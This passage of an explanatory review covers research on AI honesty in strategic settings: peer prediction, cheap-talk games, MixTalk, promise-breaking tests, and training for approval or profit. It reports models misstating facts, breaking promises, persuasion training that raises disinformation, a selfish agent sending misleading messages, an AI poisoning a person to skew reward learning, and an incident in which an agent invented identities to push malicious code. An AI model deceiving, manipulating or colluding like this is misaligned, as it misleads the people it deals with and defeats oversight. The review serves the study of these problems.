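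Honesty is therefore an equilibrium, but not the only one. If every inspector always says "good", nobody gains by inspecting the cars. This can even pay more than honesty: under a scheme that pays 1 whenever two reports match, always saying "good" earns 1, while honesty earns 0.68. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett, 2016) shows that honesty is typically not the best-paid equilibrium in the original method, and modifies the method so that it is.

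That method requires the designer to know how likely each impression is. Kong and Schoenebeck (2016) prove in *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* that, for a large class of schemes, honesty can't pay strictly more than every alternative if the designer lacks this knowledge. For example, the inspectors could all swap the words "good" and "poor" and earn just as much.

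Inspectors can also coordinate on something irrelevant, such as colour. Suppose half the cars are red, and every inspector reports "good" for red cars and "poor" for the rest. Each report then predicts the others perfectly and scores 0.69, about ten times the honest average, and nobody has to examine a car's condition. In *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) prove that when inspectors share signals that take little effort to observe, no scheme can guarantee that honest reporting scores best if it uses only the reports and no information about how the signals are distributed. They also cite experiments on peer prediction. People reported truthfully in some of these, but in one they colluded on uninformative answers.

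Another problem is that inspectors usually see more than they can report. Frongillo and Kash (2025), in *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports*, study people who reduce detailed impressions to one of two answers. Under several well-known schemes, most of the equilibria that exist with only two possible impressions disappear when more are possible. Frongillo and Kash design a scheme that keeps more of these equilibria.

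Gao and colleagues recommend occasional checks by a trusted evaluator instead. An inspector is paid for matching the evaluator when there is a check, and gets a fixed amount otherwise. Suppose a match pays 1, an inspection takes effort worth 0.02, and the evaluator is as accurate as the inspectors. An honest inspector matches the evaluator 68 per cent of the time and one who guesses matches half the time, so checking about 11 per cent of cars makes inspection worthwhile whatever the others do. If unchecked reports instead earned 1 for matching another inspector, the evaluator would have to check 68 per cent of cars for honest inspectors to earn as much, net of effort, as inspectors who all report the colour. More checks are needed because the peer payments reward collusion on every unchecked car.

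Larger payments allow rarer checks, as *Spot Check Equivalence* (2024) notes. Paying 10 for a match would reduce the required checking rate from 11 per cent to about 1 per cent. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown had already used the fixed-payment method when students graded each other's work, and reported that it worked well over three years of a large class.

Peer prediction may still be useful when there is no trusted evaluator, as with AI models more capable than any available judge. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, trained a language model with 8 billion parameters to give deceptive answers, then retrained it on peer-prediction scores based on the predictions of a model about sixty times smaller. The retraining recovered most of the lost accuracy and worked better than retraining on direct verdicts from a judge with 7 billion parameters. In separate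 tests, direct judging was worse than guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times the judge's size, while peer prediction still worked when they were more than 100 times the size of the predicting model.

The method worked well in mathematics, physics and biology, but its scores were almost unrelated to accuracy in the humanities and negatively related to accuracy in general knowledge. Collusion also remained a danger. In a test with four participants and a larger predicting model, deceptive answers scored higher than honest ones once at least two participants were deceptive. A much smaller predicting model still favoured honesty when two were deceptive, but gave inconsistent results when three were.

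## What do language models tell a counterpart when honesty costs them?

A language model can play the dealer's agent without being trained to. A researcher describes the game in a prompt, tells the model the car's quality and reads its message. Hasani Balyani and colleagues did this with the game of free messages, in which the dealer wants the price to exceed the quality by a fixed bias. The game was the same, although their prompts used an abstract number between 0 and 1 instead of a car.

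The researchers tested eight models. Four were reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer (GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi-K3). The other four, which they class as non-reasoning, were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Llama 3.3 70B. Each model received the quality, the bias and both sides' payoffs, and sent one short message. Some prompts were neutral, some told the model to maximise its own payoff, and some told it that it was important to communicate accurately and honestly. The researchers collected 39,569 messages, 12,000 of them under a plan they had registered in advance.

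The buyer's agent was a statistical program called a decoder. It compared a model's messages with the true qualities, learned what each message usually meant, and set the price to match.

### Announcing the quality plus the bias

Hasani Balyani and colleagues scored the messages from 0, if they gave the decoder no information, to 1, if they always identified which of twenty equal ranges the quality fell in. The table compares the average scores with the highest score possible in any equilibrium. It leaves out Llama, which broke the format rules in 16 per cent of its messages.

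| Bias | Information in the models' messages | Most that an equilibrium allows |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.996 | 1.000 |
| 0.01 | 0.960 | 0.529 |
| 0.04 | 0.907 | 0.327 |
| 0.08 | 0.852 | 0.221 |
| 0.12 | 0.815 | 0.183 |

With a positive bias, the models revealed between 1.8 and 4.5 times as much as they would in the best equilibrium. Their messages became less informative as the bias grew, but far more slowly than the theory predicts. Whether the prompt stressed payoffs or honesty made almost no difference.

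Most messages were the quality plus the bias. With a bias of 0.12 and a car of quality 0.5, for example, a typical message was "0.62". When the bias was 0.01, 99.5 per cent of the numbers were within 0.002 of that sum. These results combine all three kinds of prompt, so the models were adding the bias even when the prompt stressed honesty. Some of Cai and Wang's students did the same.

### Why informative messages need not be honest

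A high score means that a receiver who knows how a model usually reports the quality can work out the true value, whether or not the model told the truth. A model that always reported the exact quality, one that always added 0.12 and one that always reported 1 minus the quality would be equally easy to decode.

Being informative also did not reduce the models' payoffs. The decoder had learned to subtract the extra 0.12, so it paid 0.5 for the car that a model had advertised at 0.62, which left the dealer with a loss of 0.0144. With the equilibrium's two vague messages, the average loss would have been 0.0496, more than three times as large.

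In Crawford and Sobel's theory, precise messages fail because the buyer's agent interprets them in a fixed way, which the dealer's agent can exploit by claiming a little more. The decoder couldn't be exploited this way because it worked out what a model's numbers meant only after the model had sent them. If a model had exaggerated more, the decoder would have subtracted more.

We would also expect the same messages from a model that was trying to deceive. If it thought the buyer's agent would take its number at face value, it could get the price it wanted by adding exactly the bias. But the messages may not have been lies. A bare "0.62" could be a false claim about the quality or an open suggestion about what to pay.

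A test of the models' honesty would need a counterpart they could exploit. For instance, if a buyer's agent believed any number it was told, the dealer would lose 0.0144 by telling the truth and nothing by adding the bias. Hasani Balyani and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't show what the models would do when vagueness benefits them, and propose testing this next.

### What the models did with a hint

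Perhaps the models were so informative because they couldn't work out the vaguer equilibrium. To test this, the researchers told them how many intervals the equilibrium has. The reasoning models then often named a correct interval, while the non-reasoning models almost never did. Gemini 3.5 Flash named one in 84 to 99 per cent of its messages, depending on the bias, GPT-5.5 in 65 to 80 per cent, and Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi-K3 in 20 to 64 per cent.

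The original analysis missed this result because it took only the first number in each message and fitted a single straight line relating those numbers to the qualities. That works when every message is a plain number, but the models that received the hint used several formats. The program treated "Interval 7" as the number 7, and a statement that the quality lay between 0.51 and 0.74 as 0.51. With a bias of 0.01, GPT-5.5 correctly stated the equilibrium's intervals in 80 per cent of its messages, but the program reported that the model was using only two intervals, with an information score of 0.17.

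Once the researchers gave each format its own rule, the analysis found six of the seven intervals and a score of 0.54, close to the equilibrium's 0.53. They also compared the text of each message with the correct intervals, which needs no decoder. The figures in the table above were unaffected because nearly all the messages behind them were plain numbers.

A formula for counting intervals was also wrong, and could never have found more than two in any data. Both faulty methods were in the plan the researchers registered before collecting messages. Registering a method in advance stops researchers from picking one that gives the result they want, but it doesn't ensure that the method is correct.

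Even the corrected result doesn't prove that the models can derive the equilibrium, because the formula for the intervals is in the literature and they may have recalled it from their training data. The researchers also told the models to expect two more intervals than the true number, which is impossible in any equilibrium. Gemini 3.5 Flash still stated the true intervals in 9 to 35 per cent of its messages. No other model did so in more than 2 per cent. GPT-5.5 used the false number and sent labels such as "Interval 9".

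The correct hint left the dealer worse off in 29 of the 32 combinations of model and bias, as expected when the decoder rewards precision. The reasoning models could state the equilibrium when someone described it, but they had no reason to play it unless asked.

### When the buyer can check some of the facts

A seller's agent usually makes some claims that the buyer can check and others that the buyer can't. *Verification Required* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, 2026) studies this mixture using MixTalk, a game in which language models play both sender and receiver. The sender knows 12 or 24 facts about a used car, a job applicant or an insurance claim, and chooses which to state and whether to state them truthfully. The receiver can check only half of the facts, and can make only two to four checks in the smaller games and three to eight in the larger ones. It then estimates all the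 facts.

The sender gains when the receiver overrates some of the facts and gets others right. It loses a little for each fact it states, and it takes a heavy penalty if a reliable check contradicts what it said. The receiver scores points for accuracy and loses points for each check. Five models played each other in both roles, in 30 versions of the game. The table shows their average results in the games with 12 facts.

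| Model | Score as sender | Accuracy as receiver | Spent on checks | Score as receiver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.46 | 0.36 |
| Grok-4.1-Fast | 0.51 | 0.86 | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.51 | 0.83 | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.47 | 0.83 | 1.03 | −0.20 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.43 | 0.84 | 0.33 | 0.52 |

Mahmud and colleagues conclude that good senders tend to be poor receivers and vice versa, but they tested only five models, too few to establish a trade-off between the two skills. Four of the models fit the pattern well. Kimi was the best sender of the five and a weak receiver, while Gemini was the worst sender and a strong receiver. GPT-4.1-mini did badly in both roles. With it included, the models' overall ratings as senders and as receivers are almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.06.

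The good senders were also not gullible as receivers. All five models were about equally accurate, and a receiver's score is roughly its accuracy minus its spending on checks. GPT-4.1-mini came last because it spent two to four times as much on checks as the others, and Kimi's low score also came mainly from overspending. The pattern was the same in the games with 24 facts.

Advice reduced the waste. The researchers worked out how often the most successful receiver in each game had checked each kind of claim, then gave Grok a summary and a spending limit. In the larger games, its spending on checks fell by 19 per cent and its score rose by 6 per cent, with no loss of accuracy.

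The senders differed more in their methods than in their scores. In the smaller games, Kimi and Grok misstated checkable facts at the same rate. With 24 facts, Kimi kept that rate and receivers caught it more often, while Grok cut its rate by more than half and became the best sender. Gemini relied on omission, leaving out about half of what mattered in the smaller games and three quarters in the larger ones, which made receivers more suspicious. GPT-4.1-mini hardly ever misstated anything and still scored 0.47 in the smaller games, not far below Kimi's 0.53. Under the threat of a heavy penalty, telling the truth lowered a sender's score only a little.

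In the larger games, the best model for the sender or the receiver depended on which model the other side used, and these best choices formed a cycle. A seller that knew which model a buyer was using could therefore gain by choosing its own model accordingly.

### No checks and full checks

Mahmud and colleagues also varied how much the receiver could check, with Grok as the sender and GPT-5-mini as the receiver. Grok invented and exaggerated far more when checks were impossible and claims carried no penalty. When GPT-5-mini learned the truth about every fact Grok mentioned, Grok mostly stopped inventing things and instead left out facts unfavourable to it. GPT-5-mini's estimates were most accurate with full checks and least accurate with none.

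Grok's behaviour changed as the theories of cheap talk and disclosure would suggest, but the comparison covers only this one pair of models. Claims were also free in the version without checks, which may explain part of the extra exaggeration. If stating a fact still costs something under full checks, a sender may leave it out because it isn't worth the expense, just as some sellers would not pay to have a certificate authenticated. Silence under full checks therefore needn't mean that the unravelling argument failed.

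Checking every statement for accuracy doesn't protect against true statements that mislead. Starace and Soule (2026), in *Intentional Deception as Controllable Capability in LLM Agents*, built a system to deceive other agents and found that most of its successful deceptions used true statements with a misleading emphasis. Because they designed the system to deceive, the result doesn't show how often a model would mislead in this way unprompted.

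### Broken promises

A seller's agent can also promise to do something, such as hold a car until Friday. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used six well-known group games to test whether models keep such promises when they would gain by breaking them. In one game, each of three players has 5 tokens and decides how many to put into a common pool. The pool grows by half, and the players share it equally. If all three promise to contribute everything and do so, each ends up with 7.5 tokens. If one breaks its promise and contributes nothing, it ends up with 10 and the others with 5 each.

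In each test, the researchers told one model what it and the other players had publicly announced, then asked what it would actually do. They tested every possible combination of announcements in groups of three, four and five. They ran each case five times and used the model's most common answer.

On average, the nine models broke their promises in 56.6 per cent of cases. The rates ranged from 29 per cent for Qwen3-30B to 68 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash. They hardly changed with the size of the group, and depended more on whether breaking the promise would harm it. Models broke their promises 73 per cent of the time when they could gain by it without harming the group. For example, if a task needs one volunteer and two players have promised to do it, one of them can stay at home and the task will still get done. When a model's gain would harm the group, as with the tokens, it broke its promise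 38 per cent of the time.

Some broken promises benefited the other players. In a fishing game where the lake collapses if the total catch is too large, models often caught less than they had announced when this would save the lake.

The average of 56.6 per cent is difficult to interpret without knowing what the models would have done if they had announced nothing. Three of the games have two possible actions and three have six. Because the tests cover every announcement equally, a player that ignored its own announcements would break its word half the time in the games with two actions and five times in six in the games with six, or 66.7 per cent of the time overall if each game counts equally. GPT-5-mini's rate was also 66.7 per cent at every group size, as expected if its promises had no influence on its actions. Most of the other models broke fewer promises than this, so their announcements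 may have had a little influence.

The models' explanations support the same conclusion. Shi and colleagues had another model, GPT-5.1, read the explanations for 20,428 broken promises and rate how much awareness each one showed that the model was breaking its word. For most models, most explanations showed little or none, and many didn't mention the announcement. The researchers take this to mean that the models were pursuing the highest payoff without reflecting on their promises. This is plausible, but they had asked the models for only brief reasoning, and the models may have considered their promises without mentioning them.

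Three features of the tests made promises easy to break. The experimenters had chosen the announcements, the prompt told the model to maximise its payout, and the other players existed only as a line in the prompt, so there was nobody to let down. The result would be hard to call deception under Ward and colleagues' definition, because the models had not used the announcements to influence anyone. But a real counterpart that relied on such a promise would lose just as much as if it had been deceived.

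Shi and colleagues argue that models which break promises someone else made for them would probably also break their own. This doesn't follow, because a model that could choose its announcement might announce the action it already planned to take, and would then have no reason to break its word.

### Does talk make play steadier?

Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, let models write their own messages. They tested four small open models by having two copies of the same model play simple games for ten rounds. In each round, both players chose between a cooperative action and a selfish one. Half of the pairs first exchanged a non-binding, one-sentence message. The researchers used four games, in which the players' interests ranged from conflicting to fully aligned, and described each in six ways, such as a business deal or international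 relations.

Without messages, players switched from one action to the other in 63.8 per cent of the rounds after the first. With messages, this fell to 18.9 per cent. Switching became significantly less common in 71 of the 96 combinations of model, game and description, and significantly more common in five.

Much of the average comes from unusual behaviour in two of the models. Without messages, Qwen and Granite switched actions more than 90 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from random choice. Most of these players alternated between the two actions for the whole game, even in a game where the cooperative action always gave a higher payoff. Messages reduced switching by 83 percentage points in Qwen and 74 in Granite, but only by 14.5 in Gemma and 8.3 in Falcon.

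Steady play isn't necessarily honest, since a player that promised to cooperate and then cheated in all ten rounds would count as perfectly steady. In every game, both players also chose the cooperative action more often when they could exchange messages, by 26 to 30 percentage points, and their average payoffs rose. The messages may therefore have helped the players coordinate, but these figures don't measure how often players did what they had said they would do.

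Some evidence suggests that what the players said mattered. Lorè and colleagues looked for a pattern in the models' internal activity that distinguished messages about mutual benefit from self-interested ones. When they removed this pattern while the models were choosing their actions, Qwen and Falcon switched more often. They ran this test only in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player gains by cheating but both do better if neither cheats than if both do.

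An earlier experiment by two of the same researchers used only that game. Lore and Heydari (2026), in *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking*, found that in most settings the average rate of cooperation followed a smoother path over the ten rounds when players could exchange messages. However, the average can be steady even when individual players are not. If half the players cooperate in odd rounds and the other half in even rounds, the rate stays at 50 per cent while every player switches every round. The later experiment avoids this problem by following each player separately.

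### What the games can show about deployed agents

Claude Sonnet 4.5 revealed far more in the game of free messages than the theory allows, but it broke 57 per cent of its promises in the test of promises. It could look unusually truthful or unreliable, depending on which experiment is quoted. The results make more sense as the behaviour of a model that directly pursues the payoff in the prompt. It names the price it wants in one game and picks the action with the highest payoff in the other, taking little account of how its counterpart will respond.

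If this is right, how a seller's agent behaves will depend heavily on what its operator asks for and what the buyer can check. The prompts in these games listed the payoffs as numbers, whereas a dealer is more likely to tell its agent to sell the car for a good price. The agent then has to decide for itself how much a lie would gain and whether it is acceptable. Honesty instructions made little difference in the game of free messages, but honesty hardly affected the dealer's payoff in that game, so the result doesn't show how well such instructions would work here.

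It is unclear whether models would deceive more in a game or in a real sale. Bluffing is a normal part of many games and harms nobody outside them, so a model may be readier to mislead a player than a customer. But a deployed agent may work for days towards a difficult goal, with tools that no player in these games had. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* describes such a case from July 2026. During a hacking test, an agent with open internet access and its safety filters off invented several identities to pressure a real software maintainer to accept malicious code. According to the report, nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone, and the maintainer refused.

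The choice of models limits the conclusions too. The players in the experiments on steadiness had only 7 to 9 billion parameters, and most of those in MixTalk were the smaller or faster versions of their makers' models. A stronger sender might better predict which claims a buyer will check, as Grok did when the number of facts doubled, while a stronger receiver might waste less on checks. The experiments can't show which side would gain more.

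Finally, most of these experiments report averages over models and prompts, but a dealer can try several models and sets of instructions and keep whichever agent brings in the most money. If one agent exaggerates in ways that buyers don't notice, it will get the best prices and the dealer will probably keep it, just as it might keep faulty gauges that make its cars look better.

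## What happens when agents are trained on how others respond to them?

A dealer who tries out several agents and keeps the one that sells the most selects for whatever persuades buyers. Training can do the same within a single model. The model writes messages, a person or another program responds, and training makes the model more likely to write the kinds of messages that won approval, a purchase or a vote.

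Suppose a seller's agent writes two pitches for each car, and one pitch in ten mentions a feature the car doesn't have. When buyers compare an honest pitch with one that includes an invented feature, they choose the dishonest one 60 per cent of the time. After each round, the dealer trains the agent on the pitches buyers chose, so that its next pitches include invented features as often as those did. The share of pitches with an invented feature rises from 10 to 12 per cent after one round, 43 per cent after ten and 85 per cent after twenty. This can happen without the agent intending to deceive, because the training rewards pitches that buyers choose, whether or not they are true.

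The outcome depends on how the buyers respond. If they could check the features, and pitches with invented features won only 40 per cent of the time, the same training would reduce the share of such pitches from 10 to about 1 per cent in ten rounds. Goodhart's law applies to this kind of training because it uses the receiver's reaction as a proxy.

### Three simulated markets

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested this kind of training in simulated sales, elections and social media. They use the title to mean competitive success that sacrifices honest and safe behaviour. They presented the work in 2026 at ICML, a machine-learning conference.

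In the sales market, a language model read the description of a real electronic product on Amazon and wrote a one-paragraph pitch. In the election, it read the biography of a real candidate for the US Congress and wrote a short campaign speech. On social media, it read a news article and wrote a post to attract likes. The prompts told the model to stay faithful to its source. El and Zou used 1,024 sources in each market for training and another 1,024 for testing. They tried two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B.

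The audience was a third model, GPT-4o mini, which played 20 characters, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. Each character read two messages, commented on them and chose one. The characters had no source to check the messages against.

El and Zou compared two training methods. Rejection fine-tuning trains the model to imitate the message most characters chose and the reasoning it wrote before that message. Text feedback also trains the model to predict the characters' comments, which may reveal what they liked about a message.

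To measure harm, El and Zou had GPT-4o answer a yes-or-no question about each message. For sales, GPT-4o judged whether the pitch recommended, justified or played down conduct that would probably count as an unfair or deceptive trade practice. For disinformation, it judged whether the message contained any number that was not in the source, a test that misses invented claims without numbers. Other questions covered populist slogans and encouragement of dangerous or illegal acts. In a check of 20 messages per question, GPT-4o agreed with human judgement on 18 messages for four of the questions and on 16 for the question about dangerous acts.

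### What the headline figures mean

El and Zou report that a 6.3 per cent rise in sales came with 14.0 per cent more deceptive marketing. A 4.9 per cent rise in vote share came with 22.3 per cent more disinformation, and a 7.5 per cent rise in engagement came with 188.6 per cent more disinformation.

Each gain is the trained model's win rate against its untrained version minus 50 per cent, so a gain of 6.3 means that the trained model won 56.3 per cent of the time. The gains don't measure growth in total sales, votes or likes. The increases in harm are relative to the share of messages GPT-4o flagged before training, which was often small. The table gives the results behind the headline figures and some others from the same markets for comparison.

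| Market and harm | Model and method | Wins against untrained model | Flagged before | Flagged after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, misrepresentation | Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 56.3% | 2.28% | 2.41% |
| Sales, misrepresentation | Llama, text feedback | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections, disinformation | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 52.4% | 5.70% | 6.97% |
| Elections, disinformation | Llama, text feedback | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
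| Social media, disinformation | Qwen, text feedback | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media, disinformation | Llama, text feedback | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

Only in the social media headline do both figures come from the same model and method. In the sales headline, the gain of 6.3 comes from Llama with rejection fine-tuning, which increased misrepresentation by 5.7 per cent, while the 14.0 per cent increase in misrepresentation comes from Llama with text feedback. The election headline combines Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's increase in disinformation.

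The sales result is also weak. El and Zou ran GPT-4o's check three times, and it flagged between 1.76 and 2.54 per cent of Llama's pitches before training. That spread is larger than the rise after training, from 2.28 to 2.60 per cent, which amounts to about three more pitches in 1,024. The social media result is much more reliable. GPT-4o flagged between 1.6 and 1.8 per cent of Qwen's posts in every check before training, and between 4.7 and 4.9 per cent afterwards.

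The extra misrepresentation that GPT-4o detected can explain only a little of the increase in sales. Even if each of the three additional misleading pitches turned a loss into a win, they would account for only 0.3 of the 5.9 points that Llama gained. Unless GPT-4o missed most of the deception, the audience mainly preferred the new pitches for other reasons.

### Where harm did not increase

Llama's social media posts became more popular while containing fewer invented figures. El and Zou also repeated the experiments with a second simulated audience, describing its members only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The trained models again won more often than their untrained versions. On average, misrepresentation rose by 18 per cent and populism by 19 per cent, but election disinformation didn't change and encouragement of dangerous acts fell by about 6 per cent.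 Training a model to be more popular therefore doesn't always increase harm, and the effect depends partly on the audience.

El and Zou then showed real people pairs of pitches for 49 products. The participants preferred the trained Llama's pitch in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2 per cent, which is close to the simulated result. The statistical test treats all the choices as independent, although each of the 38 participants made many of them, so it probably overstates the certainty of the result. The comparison also measures only first impressions. In one example, a trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention the material. A real customer who received a case made of something else could return it and leave a bad review, but the simulated customers couldn't.

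### Training agents to bargain

Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, rewarded agents for profit instead of approval. The agents traded groceries such as rice and tinned tuna. The buyer's maximum price was always above the seller's minimum, so both could gain from a deal. In every round, both sides sent a message and named a price. If the buyer offered at least as much as the seller asked, they traded at the midpoint of the two prices.

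The researchers trained Qwen3-8B, rewarding it for the share it won of the gap between the buyer's and seller's limits. Another model, GPT-5.2, rated its honesty from 0 (outright lies) to 4 (full helpfulness). Training only the buyer lowered the average price by about 45 per cent of the gap and the buyer's honesty rating by 0.35. Training only the seller raised the average price by 35 or 47 per cent of the gap, depending on the algorithm, and lowered the seller's honesty rating by up to 0.72. With one algorithm, the average price rose above the buyer's limit, so untrained buyers lost money on average.

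When the researchers trained one model to play both roles against itself, prices mostly moved in the seller's favour rather than settling at an even split of the gap. The two sides also missed more deals, which reduced their combined gains by up to 14 per cent of the gap in games where only one side knew the other's limit.

The trained agents may not have become more profitable by lying. In one published example, the model made nearly the same polite remarks before and after joint training, but named more aggressive prices afterward. Untrained models also misled their counterparts and gained little from it. When only one side knew the other's limit, that side usually got less than half of the gap between the two limits.

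Training on results doesn't always make a model noticeably less honest. In *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), 50 steps of training towards business goals raised the rate of deception by 2 percentage points, which was not a clear change. Fifty steps may have been too few to show an effect. In another test, training on examples graded for deception made the model's lies more successful in some conversations, but didn't clearly change how often it lied.

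### A selfish agent in a cooperative team

Agents can learn to mislead each other without using human language. In 2020, Blumenkamp and Prorok showed this in *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* with simulated robots that exchanged lists of numbers. These messages had no preset meanings, and the robots learned what to send and how to respond by being rewarded for completing tasks together.

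In two of the tasks, six robots explored an area and earned rewards for visiting places that none of them had visited before. In the third, 16 robots had to reach their own destinations without blocking each other. Once the team had learned a task, Blumenkamp and Prorok replaced one robot with a selfish one that learned to maximise only its own reward, while the others kept their old behaviour. The researchers then let the others learn again. The table shows the average reward per robot.

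| Task | Team without messages | Team with messages | Team after selfish robot joins | Selfish robot | Team after retraining | Selfish robot after team retrains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explore whole area | 63.2 | 67.1 | 45.6 | 103.7 | 60.8 | 32.9 |
| Explore one side | 38.9 | 52.9 | 34.8 | 90.9 | 50.8 | 10.4 |
| Reach destinations | 22.4 | 29.1 | 8.9 | 37.7 | 27.1 | 5.6 |

In each task, the selfish robot earned more than twice as much reward when it could send messages as when it couldn't. To see what the messages meant, Blumenkamp and Prorok trained a program to reconstruct what each cooperative robot had observed from the message it sent. The program worked well for the cooperative robots but poorly for the selfish one, whose messages also misled the others about which places the team had covered. The selfish robot's reward had no term for deception or harm to the others. When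 the robots worked in separate areas and didn't compete for anything, its messages made no difference.

After retraining, the other robots regained most of what they had lost, and the selfish robot earned less than if it had sent no messages. The retrained team kept most of the benefit of communication in the second and third tasks, but in the first it did no better than a team that had never communicated.

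The selfish robot had no chance to adapt in turn in this test, and Blumenkamp and Prorok left it to future work to train both sides together. Economists have also studied learning algorithms in Crawford and Sobel's game of free messages, for example in *Cheap Talking Algorithms* by Daniele Condorelli and Massimiliano Furlan. The theory of that game suggests that if both sides keep learning, they can settle on messages that give broad intervals but not on precise claims.

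### Influencing what another party's AI learns

A buyer's agent may have to learn what the buyer wants by watching what the buyer does, which gives a seller another way to influence the agent. Suppose a dealer has too many estate cars and persuades a buyer to look at several. The buyer's agent may conclude that the buyer likes estates and keep searching for them, even though it has never believed a false statement about a car.

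*On Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios* studies a game in which two people each have an AI that makes vaccines for them. The two people want two types of vaccine in different proportions, and each AI has to learn its user's preference from what people say they want. One of the AIs can poison the other person, who then gives no feedback, so that person's AI doesn't learn what to make. The first AI has a reason to do this if its own user benefits from the resulting change in production.

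The proposed remedy is to build AIs that assume all people want similar things, an assumption the essay calls a shared value prior. The first AI can then learn about its own user's wishes from the other person's choices, so poisoning that person would destroy useful information. Suppose making the right type of vaccine is worth 10 to the first AI's user and making the wrong type is worth nothing. The AI has a 60 per cent chance of choosing correctly on its own. If it assumes a 90 per cent probability that the other person wants the same type as its user, hearing what that person wants raises this chance to 90 per cent. Listening is therefore worth 3, and the AI won't poison the other person if doing so is worth only 2.

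But the first AI may later learn enough from its own user to be right 90 per cent of the time without listening to anyone else. In this example, hearing the other person's choice then adds nothing, so poisoning them becomes worthwhile. One reader raised this objection to the remedy, and the author agreed it was a problem. An AI that stayed uncertain for longer would still have a reason to listen, but it might serve its user less well.

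Another reader pointed out that an AI that can observe many people could learn enough from some and manipulate the rest. The author added that each of several manipulators might leave the others to preserve the useful information. The assumption of similar wishes may also be false. Even if it is true, it could lead an AI to interrogate people for information instead of poisoning them.

Manipulation can also make people's behaviour useless as evidence of what they want. The essay proves that this happens when a manipulator can make a person behave in any way it likes and its choice doesn't depend on what that person wants. It also suggests that the same is true whenever an observer doesn't know whether manipulation has taken place. That seems too strong, because an observer who thinks manipulation is unlikely can still learn something.

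The essay defines manipulation as influencing someone's actions in a way that leaves them worse off. A commenter objected that almost anything said to a large group will leave somebody worse off, so this definition would cover most public communication. Until there is a better definition, it is hard to train an AI to avoid manipulation without also discouraging it from sharing useful information.

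### Training remedies and their costs

Wei and colleagues tried several ways to stop their Old Bailey prosecutors from lying to win convictions. Misrepresenting evidence, inventing it and pressing the juror to change their mind were among the tactics most strongly linked to the juror's belief in guilt. But logical argument was also linked to that belief, so a model could become more persuasive without deception or pressure.

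The researchers first gave the models a list of acceptable and unacceptable tactics. This reduced the number of unacceptable tactics per game by 6 per cent in the smaller model and 14 per cent in the larger one, but further training to persuade soon undid the improvement. In their reasoning, the models sometimes identified a tactic as forbidden and then used it anyway. Training them first on examples of honest persuasion helped more, but this effect also faded.

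A penalty for each unacceptable tactic worked better. It reduced the number of these tactics by 57 and 55 per cent, or by 72 and 61 per cent when the models had first learned from honest examples by GPT-5.4-mini. False statements were harder to remove than pressure on the juror. The penalty also limited how persuasive the models became. With honest examples and the penalty, their effect on the juror's belief grew by 31 and 49 per cent, compared with about 75 and 130 per cent in the earlier runs without either.

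The model that decided when to apply the penalty also played the juror and judged the final results. The prosecutors may therefore have learned partly to avoid tactics that this model could recognise. A different judge, or people with access to the evidence, would be a better test.

Wei and colleagues also trained the models to recognise fabricated claims. The models became almost perfect at this but used about as many unacceptable tactics as before. Their reward still depended on convincing the juror, so recognising a false claim gave them no reason to leave it out.

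Another approach is to make the receiver less dependent on messages. Piazza, Behzadan and Sarkadi (2024), in *The Power in Communication*, measure one agent's power over another by how much worse off the second would be if the first sent it the most harmful message possible. They then train agents to avoid situations in which others have this power over them.

Suppose a buyer's agent can rely on the seller's report or do its own inspection. The report is worth 10 to the agent if it is honest and -10 if it is the most harmful false report, so the seller's power is 20. The inspection is worth 7 whatever the seller says. If the training subtracts a tenth of the seller's power from the value of using an honest report, the report still scores 8 and the agent relies on it. If it subtracts a fifth, the report scores only 6 and the agent does its own inspection. The agent is then safe from false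 reports but loses 3 whenever the seller would have been honest.

Subtracting a fifth is equivalent in this example to assuming that one report in five will be the most harmful one possible. That assumption makes sense if sellers are that hostile, but it wastes useful information if they usually tell the truth. Piazza and colleagues report that the method made agents more resistant to harmful messages in two simulated environments. They chose environments with more than one acceptable way to complete the task, because an agent can only become less dependent on messages if it has something else to rely on.
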